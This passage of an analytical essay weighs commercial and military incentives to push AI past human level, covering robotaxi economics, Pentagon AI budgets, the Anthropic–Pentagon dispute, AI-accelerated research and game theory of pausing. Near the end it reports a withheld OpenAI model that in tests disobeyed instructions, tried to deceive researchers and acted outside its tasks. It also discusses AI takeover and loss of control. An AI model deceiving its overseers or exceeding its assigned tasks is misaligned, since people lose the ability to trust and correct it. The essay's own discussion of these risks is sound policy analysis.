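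California publishes the most detailed figures. Waymo gave a record 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, but its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The fare for each paid mile therefore has to cover the cost of electricity and wear for almost two miles.

It is less clear whether the business makes money. Alphabet combined Waymo's 2024 results with those of its other young companies, and the group lost $4.4 billion on revenue of about $1.6 billion. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and at the start of 2026 it still operated on a much smaller scale than Waymo.

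Chinese companies were closer to Waymo's size. Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. A month later, its competitor Pony.ai said its newest cars in Guangzhou were earning more than they cost to run. Drivers earn less in China, so an operator there saves less by replacing them and has to build a cheaper car.

Lorries should be an attractive market for self-driving software because drivers' pay is a large part of the cost of freight and the law limits drivers' hours. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer. The software still did the driving, but Aurora lost the saving in labour.

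Robotaxi passengers pay extra mainly for reasons other than safety. Zipper reports that many San Franciscans accept Waymo's higher fares for the comfort and privacy of a car with no driver. Passengers can't feel the difference between one injury crash in 265,000 miles, the average for human drivers in Waymo's areas, and one in 1.5 million.

The lower crash rate saves money for whoever pays for the damage. Suppose a ride is five miles long and an injury crash costs $100,000. Crashes then add $1.89 to the cost of the ride at the human rate and 34 cents at Waymo's. Superhuman driving saves $1.55, which is useful but probably much less than the driver's pay. A perfect car would save only another 34 cents. On these numbers, an operator profits from getting well past the average driver but has little financial reason to improve further.

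### The accident that closed Cruise

The damages a company pays after a crash don't include the cost of losing permission to operate. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi then moved another 20 feet to the kerb with the woman pinned under it. She survived, and Cruise paid her roughly $10 million.

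Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. State regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the accident and fined it. General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, about a thousand times the settlement. GM blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the accident was not the only cause. Still, operators that saw this happen have a strong reason to spend more on safety than their insurance bills alone would justify.

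The accident ended one company but did not stop the technology. IIHS reports that Waymo's driverless cars drove 13.5 million miles in San Francisco in 2024, up from 70,000 in 2022. Passengers and regulators evidently distinguished between the two operators, though they might not have if Waymo had had a similar accident the same month.

### Drivers, cities and vandals

Lost work has produced the most persistent opposition. Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have been working and earning less since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by the data company Gridwise (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*), though other changes in the market may have contributed. The Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry drivers, persuaded California's legislature in 2023 and 2024 to pass bills requiring a person in heavy autonomous lorries. Governor Gavin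 Newsom vetoed both bills.

Opponents did better in New York. A City Journal writer who favours robotaxis says they remain illegal there mainly because of concern for drivers' jobs. Robotaxi companies have spent millions of dollars on lobbying in the city and state, according to Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*. But in 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew her support for a bill that would have let Waymo operate outside New York City, and Waymo's permit to test in the city with a driver on board expired in March.

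California already allowed robotaxis, so drivers who wanted to block driverless vehicles had to get a bill passed and signed by the governor. New York did not allow robotaxis, so the companies needed a new law and opponents only had to prevent it. Opponents can therefore achieve much more with the same political effort where a technology still needs permission.

City governments have had less success. In August 2023 California's regulators let Waymo and Cruise sell rides at all hours throughout San Francisco, over the objections of city officials. After Waymo cars killed animals in the city, residents protested and Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, urged state lawmakers to let communities vote on whether to allow autonomous cars (eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*), a decision that belongs to the state. Waymo still had its busiest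 month in California in September 2026.

Some opponents have disabled or destroyed robotaxis. In the summer of 2023, San Francisco activists disabled them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A crowd in the city's Chinatown burned a Waymo in February 2024, and people burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests against immigration raids. Waymo temporarily suspended service in parts of Los Angeles. The cars were convenient targets during those protests, so the fires may have had little to do with AI.

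These opponents reacted to harm they had seen and income they expected to lose, and none objected that the cars drove too well. The cones appeared before there was much evidence that robotaxis were safer than people. The largest setback followed an accident in which a car did something a human driver probably would not have done. The unions would object just as much to a machine that only matched their members. Bostrom imagined a different kind of opposition, which begins when people see that machines may surpass them.

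Better safety data have changed people's arguments more than which side they take. Officials responsible for road safety have become more favourable, as Adkins's statement shows. But according to City Journal, the New York report largely concedes that robotaxis are safer than typical drivers and compares them with professional drivers instead. Zipper argues that pleasant and plentiful robotaxis will increase traffic and could raise the total number of deaths. If Waymo's figure of 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile held everywhere, driverless cars that replaced all human driving would have to cover more than five times today's distance before injury crashes rose. Zipper's argument is stronger where robotaxis draw people away from trains, which are already very safe.

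Safety data also don't help a driver who has lost her income. They may even hurt her, since a regulator who accepts the data has less reason to require human drivers.

### A superb driver need do nothing else

Driving is good evidence that a market can carry AI past the average person and keep paying for it, but it does little to advance general AI, because a robotaxi operator gains nothing from a car that can also write software or design drugs. The revenue is also small so far. At $20 a ride, 500,000 rides a week would bring in about $520 million a year. Anthropic earned that much from its customers about every three days in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo has also depended on money from Alphabet and outside investors, so it has probably competed with Alphabet's general models for funds instead of helping to fund them.

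Contrary to Bostrom's second claim, driving also has something close to a natural stopping point. Crashes cannot fall below zero, and many of those that remain are beyond the car's control. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of the company's more serious crashes and found that most were other drivers' mistakes.

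Rare situations are the one part of driving that might need broader intelligence. Waymo's cars have driven into flood water and through an active police operation, and many came to a standstill at junctions when a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. Liu says about 95 percent of the situations in which autonomous vehicles fail are routine for people. A car that understood floods and police officers as a person does would handle them better, so operators have some use for advances in general models. But they can also pay call-centre staff to help with the occasional difficult case, which limits what they would spend on a more intelligent car.

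## What do armed forces want from AI, and how far does their money push it?

Armed forces always have a reason to want better AI, because they measure their equipment against an enemy's, and the enemy keeps improving. A robotaxi operator, by contrast, has little reason to pay for driving much safer than its cars already manage. Bostrom mentioned this "strong military motive" in one sentence and did not say what armed forces would do with the AI. So far they have mostly wanted speed and numbers, and they pay for only a small part of frontier model development.

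### Speed, numbers and intelligence

Armed forces collect far more images and intercepted messages than their analysts can read. The American military used Anthropic's model Claude to help analyse intelligence during the 2026 war with Iran, according to two defence officials cited by TribLive. A model that reads only as well as a competent analyst is still very useful if it can read a million pages overnight. A smarter model would help with harder questions, such as what an enemy government intends, but a commander has no quick way to check the answer.

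Targeting software saves labour too. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images with other data to suggest targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to do targeting work that had occupied more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Speed also makes accuracy more important, because a unit that approves ten times as many targets with the same error rate will strike ten times as many wrong ones.

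With drones, the main advantage is numbers. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of combat in 1916:

fighting strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

A force outnumbered three to one needs units nine times as effective to be equal. The model assumes that every unit can fire at every enemy unit, which is rarely true, but it explains why generals may prefer many adequate drones to a few excellent ones. Cheap drones can also be expensive to shoot down. The Pentagon plans to pay about $4.3 million for each Patriot interceptor missile, so a defender who fires one at a $50,000 drone spends about 85 times as much as the attacker. *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, would consider giving up some of its most sophisticated weapons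 to afford cheap autonomous ones. The software in these drones doesn't have to be very capable. In Ukraine both sides jam radio links, so a drone that can finish its attack without one is worth having even if a human pilot would fly it better.

Cyber operations offer the clearest military case for AI that outperforms people. An attacker wants to find a flaw in the enemy's software that nobody else has found, and the defender wants to find it first. Hiring more people of ordinary ability may not help either side. The attacker's advantage ends when the defender repairs the flaw, so each side has a continuing reason to want a better model than its opponent's.

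Planning falls between these cases. Much of it is working out how to move fuel, spare parts and people, and a fast, reliable system is enough for that. A superhuman strategist would be worth far more, but wars are rare and nobody can fight the same one twice to compare plans. Developers could train a model on war games, but it would learn to win under the game designers' assumptions.

### What the Pentagon asked for and what Congress may give

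In April 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $102.5 billion of this to new technology and autonomy:

| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Drones and defences against them | $53.6 billion |
| Computing infrastructure for AI | $46 billion |
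| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | $2.4 billion |
| Other AI projects, including intelligence reporting and cyber operations | $0.5 billion |

The Defense Autonomous Working Group, a small office that tests drones with special forces, would get $54.6 billion in fiscal year 2027, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) adds $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems and more than $20 billion for cyber capabilities, much of which has nothing to do with AI.

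Most of the drone money would not pay for AI. The Pentagon wants $16.9 billion to buy unmanned vehicles, $14.4 billion to defend against enemy ones and $13.5 billion to supply troops under attack. "Collaborative autonomy", the heading closest to AI, gets $4.5 billion. The $46 billion for computing is more relevant to frontier models, because it would pay for government-owned data centres that could train AI as well as run it. That is almost a quarter of the $200 billion that Epoch AI projected for the chips and buildings behind one of the largest training runs of 2030.

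Congress may not provide the $102.5 billion. The Pentagon put all of it into a $350 billion package that needs a separate law. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, has said that a bill of that size is "not going to happen" (Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026)). Senators have proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* gives the autonomous warfare group an additional $3 billion and puts far more into missiles.

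China publishes no figure for its spending on military AI. Its official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $250 billion, which many foreign analysts think understates its military spending. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University, gives the best-known estimate of its AI spending. It examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and concluded that China's armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The contracts predate today's large models, so the figure is a poor guide to spending in 2026. The Chinese military can also use AI it did not pay to develop. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the military had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for intelligence work.

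Private investors have much more money to put into AI than the Pentagon does. Anthropic alone raised more from them in the first half of 2026 than the Pentagon's entire request for technology and autonomy, and its binding computing contracts are worth over nine times what the Pentagon is seeking for AI infrastructure.

### When defence paid for AI research

This reverses how the field began. Bostrom quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who blamed decades of slow progress on the loss of defence money. In the mid-1960s, after the Soviet Union's Sputnik satellite alarmed the United States, generous military funding gave AI researchers access to $10 million computers. The money declined after the Vietnam War, and researchers had to use $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of the decade.

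computing power available = money for the machine × computing power per dollar

Spending on each computer used for AI research fell by a factor of 1,000 while computing power per dollar rose about as much, so AI programs were stuck at roughly one million instructions per second, which Moravec compared to an insect's brain. When budgets could hardly fall any further, cheaper chips brought faster machines. Researchers had ten million instructions per second by 1993 and more than a hundred million by 1997.

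Moravec's account explains the stagnation of AI hardware better than it explains the failure to reach human level. Even with $10 million machines, researchers in the late 1980s would have had only about a billion instructions per second, and Bostrom's lower estimate for the brain is 100,000 times higher. Some funding also continued. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, partly on a self-driving vehicle and battle-planning software, but fell well short of its goals.

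Still, a few officials and legislators slowed AI research by cutting its funding, without having to ban it. Opponents can't rely on that method now, because AI developers would keep their main customers and investors even if the Pentagon bought no AI. For the same reason, more military money would affect the pace of AI less than it once did, unless private investment collapsed.

### Fear of the other side's lead

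A government can want AI even if it expects no profit and no benefit from leading. Suppose it would cost a state 1 unit to build an advanced system and 10 units to face a rival that had one alone. Let *p* be the chance that the rival builds it. The state's expected costs are:

cost of building = 1

cost of holding back = 10 × *p*

The state builds if *p* is greater than 10 percent, so modest suspicion is enough to start a race. This is true even though neither side wants an advantage, unlike the countries in Vinge's argument.

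States often overestimate *p*. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful, but the United States had already expanded its own programme. Inspections can reduce such fears, which is one reason for talks between the United States and China on AI.

The example also assumes that the system is safe for the state building it. If building it added a 5 percent chance of a disaster costing 100 units, the expected cost of building would rise from 1 to 6, and the state would build only if it thought the rival was more than 60 percent likely to do so. Governments that take the danger of superintelligence seriously therefore have less reason to race. They may still race if they think a rival's system would be as dangerous to them as their own.

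Other demands on the budget also limit how much rivalry raises military spending on AI. American officials constantly cite China as a reason to spend more on AI, but legislators from both parties still prefer to fund missiles, ships and aircraft. Fear of a rival may help AI companies more by discouraging governments from restricting them than by bringing in military contracts.

### Would states sabotage a rival's superintelligence?

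*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the same fear could stop a race. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody. Rivals would have good reason to prevent either outcome. They could start by spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, and finally bomb data centres or the power stations that supply them.

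Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each side can wreck the other's project, neither can expect to win by rushing ahead. They think the most dangerous moment is when AI begins to do AI research by itself, because one side might then gain an unbeatable lead within months. They recommend that governments make clear what they would attack and when, build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and agree on inspections. They also want states to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and the United States to make more of its own chips and drones.

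Critics doubt that states could see the danger in time. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies may count chips and electricity but miss an improvement in algorithms. So a government might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. States may also disagree about when a project becomes a bid for superintelligence, since AI passes human level at different tasks in different years.

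Sabotage might also achieve too little. Bombing one data centre does not destroy a model if the developer has copies of its weights elsewhere. The Stuxnet computer virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A leading AI project has far more money than Iran's nuclear programme had, and its owners could spread the work over many sites.

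An effective attack would be very dangerous in a different way. The data centres that train frontier models also serve hospitals, banks and offices, and bombing them would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Rivals might not believe a threat to bomb them. A government that meant to carry out the threat would have an incentive to strike before the other side could protect its sites.

Hendrycks and his co-authors partly answer this by arguing that covert attacks could slow a project without starting a war, and that AI companies are easier to infiltrate than a nuclear bunker. Their argument makes delay plausible, but not lasting deterrence. If they are right even about delay, the strongest resistance to AI near human level could come from foreign intelligence services, which would be trying to stop only their rivals' AI. Bostrom left out this possibility when he wrote about political opposition.

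### Anthropic's two limits

By early 2026 the American military relied heavily on Anthropic's model, Claude. Until recently, Claude had been the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

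In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the two purposes Anthropic prohibits, but it refused to let a supplier impose limits beyond those in American law. Hegseth later accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" (Deseret News, 2026). Anthropic replied that it supported every lawful national security use except those two (TechInformed).

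On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept. He threatened to cancel the company's $200 million contract and to label it a supply-chain risk, which would stop military contractors from using Claude (Fortune (2026)). According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, he also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic remove its safeguards. That threat was hard to reconcile with the supply-chain label, since the government would be using the Act to secure a product that it was also labelling too risky to use.

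Amodei rejected the Pentagon's ultimatum on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026)), and Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Democratic senators had urged the Pentagon to withdraw the ultimatum, and the Republican Thom Tillis had asked why the two sides were arguing in public (Axios, *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026)).

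Other suppliers were ready to take Anthropic's place. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed on 23 February to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI hurried to make its own agreement just before the war with Iran began. But the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. *The Washington Post* reported on 4 March that the military was using it in the war (Tech Policy Press). Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). By September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

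Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked most of the government's measures in March and found that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the constitutional right to free speech. In August she ruled that the blacklisting was illegal.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, ruling two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation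 already under way. In the majority's view, this gave the Pentagon good reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed. Katsas rejected the free-speech claim because he found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its political opinions.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling stands for now. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

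Anthropic could afford to refuse. In February the contract was worth about 1.4 percent of its $14 billion annualised revenue, which passed $47 billion in May despite the blacklisting (Legis1). Some defence contractors stopped using Claude, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*, but other customers more than made up for them. A company that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

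Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms did not limit what the military can do with AI, because competitors accepted them. A supplier has lasting power over such a customer only if other suppliers set the same limits or have clearly worse models. A supplier also has trouble seeing how the military uses its product. After an American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played any part, and that such a use would not have broken the company's two rules.

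The Pentagon's planned data centres would further reduce suppliers' power, since a company cannot switch off a model on a computer the government controls. The military would still need a capable model to run there. No supplier could veto the military's use of an open-weight model, but the best ones are Chinese.

### The value of obedience

The dispute also showed a military reason to be wary of more intelligent AI. Officers need to predict what a weapon will do, and Katsas's opinion depended on the Pentagon's doubt that it could predict Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to weigh principles such as privacy and avoiding harm, which a general may regard as a defect. But a superintelligence without such principles could be even harder to predict, because it might carry out an order in a way its commander never imagined.

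Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, though a person does not always have to approve each shot. The policy favours systems that engineers can test thoroughly, and narrow software is easier to test than a general model that can attempt almost anything. A military that bought only what it could test would therefore mostly buy narrow systems, such as drones, rather than superintelligent AI.

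Competition weakens this preference for keeping a person in charge. If an enemy's system reacts in seconds, waiting a minute for a person to approve each response is a disadvantage. Ships already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a person's approval, because no sailor could react in time. Commanders may accept the same arrangement elsewhere if they think waiting will lose a battle.

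### Opposition to weapons that choose their targets

Human rights groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, when AI was far below human level at almost everything. They want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations on such weapons. Russia voted against. The resolution is not binding, and the states with the most advanced armed forces have generally resisted a binding treaty.

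Technology workers have had more direct influence, at least for a time. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons. That year it also stopped competing for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing its principles. Palantir and others took over the Maven work, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025. Employees of OpenAI and Google have since filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, although their employers do business with the Pentagon.

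Some of these objections would weaken as AI improved. A person who fears that drones will mistake civilians for soldiers might accept a drone that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Other objections would remain, because a person who thinks no machine should decide to kill, or who wants a human being to answer for every death, would object however well the machine performed. Neither group has to believe that AI threatens humanity's place in the world, the fear Bostrom expected to produce strong opposition. A treaty that satisfied both groups could leave companies free to develop superintelligence for every other purpose.

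## Do AI companies have reasons to stop near human level?

Bostrom thought AI had no natural stopping point because every improvement is profitable. His reason is doubtful for some products, since many businesses already decline to buy the best models and a robotaxi operator has little need for a perfect driver. But AI companies might keep improving their models even if customers wanted nothing better, because they use those models to develop new ones.

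### AI companies are their own customers

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year developing models, and a new model would let it make twice as much progress for the same money. Getting the extra progress from more staff and chips would probably cost at least another $10 billion a year, so the new model is worth about that much to the company before any sales to customers. A model with better research ideas than any person could be worth even more, because the company couldn't hire anyone to do the same work.

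Anthropic already uses Claude for AI research and development. It estimated that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind both estimates, and people still supervised the work.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude writes code faster than Anthropic's employees can review it. Anthropic therefore has a reason to want a model that reviews code better and faster than its employees do, whether or not any customer has asked for one.

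The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

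The estimate depends heavily on which models METR counts. It uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

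Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently sees its research speed as a commercial advantage worth protecting.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI explains. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to combine the two:

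rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast. To double the rate of progress, the company must also double its computing power, and AI then directly contributes a little under half of the gain. But the company buys the extra computing power because its larger research force couldn't run enough experiments without it. Tadepalli's objection therefore lowers the estimate of AI's direct contribution but strengthens the case that better AI gives a developer reasons to spend more.

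### A forecast that assumes nobody stops

METR's report changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speedup by November 2026 at less than 4 percent.

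They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to superintelligence.

Several methods give similar dates. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude does gives late 2027, and extrapolating employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These methods aren't independent, because they rely largely on recent data from one company.

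The forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it estimates how soon companies might reach this level if they don't stop, not whether they will stop. Lifland and colleagues hope they will, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Even full automation of AI research might not lead quickly to superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would cancel the benefit of extra research labour. But the shortage could still slow progress later. A company would learn whether it does by continuing, so the uncertainty gives it little commercial reason to stop.

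Some companies have tried to define a warning line in advance. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one in Anthropic's safety policy. To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

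METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Although Anthropic had written the threshold down, experts with unusual access could not say for certain when the company crossed it. This supports Bostrom's view that there is no obvious stage at which to stop.

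### When would two companies pause?

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause before building a superhuman AI researcher. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, first if building the system is safe and then if it is dangerous for whoever builds it.

| What the companies do | If building is safe | If building is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 6 each | 6 each |
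| Both proceed | 4 each | 3 each |
| One proceeds alone | 8 for that company, 2 for the other | 5 for that company, 2 for the other |

If building is safe, the companies face the prisoner's dilemma in Vinge's argument. Each does better by proceeding whatever its rival does, with a payoff of 8 instead of 6 if the rival pauses, and 4 instead of 2 if the rival proceeds. Both therefore proceed and get 4, although each would get 6 if both paused.

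The danger changes the best reply to a rival that pauses. Proceeding alone now brings 5, so a company that trusts its rival to pause will pause too and get 6. A company that expects its rival to proceed will still proceed, because 3 is better than 2. Let *q* be the chance that the rival pauses:

value of pausing = 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 4*q*

value of proceeding = 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 2*q*

Pausing is better for each company when it thinks the other is more likely to pause than not (*q* > 1/2), which doesn't require complete trust.

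Real companies would need more trust than this. An AI system that escaped control could harm the company that had paused as well as the one that built it. If that reduced the value of being left behind from 2 to 1, *q* would have to exceed two-thirds. There are also more than two developers. If a company had five rivals, each 90 percent likely to pause independently of the others, the chance that all five would pause would be only 59 percent.

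Which column is more accurate depends partly on how likely a loss of control is, how much of the damage the builder would suffer, and how long a lead lasts. If rivals can match a new model within three months, proceeding alone is worth much less than if the leader's AI researchers keep extending its lead. METR's findings make both the potential gain and the danger look larger, so they don't show which column is more accurate.

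Trust between companies depends on whether they can check one another. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and wants a way to verify that others are slowing or pausing too. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but it would be harder to tell whether those chips are being used to serve customers or to test ideas for the next model.

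### What might make a company hold back

The law could change these choices by making companies pay for harm. In the example where building is safe, if any company that proceeded faced an expected legal bill of more than 2, pausing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

But liability is a weak deterrent against disasters that would cause more damage than the company is worth. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $100 billion. A company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's valuation when it listed, can lose at most that amount, so its expected loss is at most $15 billion. That is less than Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. The company's owners would therefore have much too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, even though they would have good reason to prevent ordinary accidents.

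A company may also withhold a model that fails its safety tests. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but in tests it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

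OpenAI gave up a product it was about to sell when it badly needed revenue, which is evidence that a safety test can stop a launch. But customers don't want an agent that lies to them, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the model. A dangerous model that customers liked would be a harder test of its restraint. OpenAI also kept developing AI, releasing GPT-6.2 seven weeks later.

A developer can withhold a model from customers and still use it for research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that progress in the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, and that the continuing acceleration is visible only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A company could therefore limit the AI it sells to about human level while continuing to build more capable AI.

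The most serious reason to stop is that developers could lose control of what they build. Anthropic is unsure whether developers can keep AI aligned, meaning faithful to the goals they intend, if it fully takes over its own improvement. Rare faults could become more common and harder to understand as each model builds the next, until nobody controls the result. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

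In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei takes the danger seriously but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. He thinks developers can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but that leaves the decision to people whose company would lose most by stopping.

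Executives may also fear the public reaction to an accident like the one that helped to close Cruise. A disaster at one AI company could lead to restrictions on all of them, so they share an interest in avoiding one. But a company that takes a risk keeps all the profit and would bear only part of the industry's loss. Fear of public anger could also lead companies to keep models secret, since people can't object to a model they don't know about.

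### Could companies sell the benefits without superintelligence?

Companies would find it easier to stop if they could keep most of their sales. Several researchers have proposed kinds of AI that would do much of what customers want without relying on one general system that pursues its own goals.

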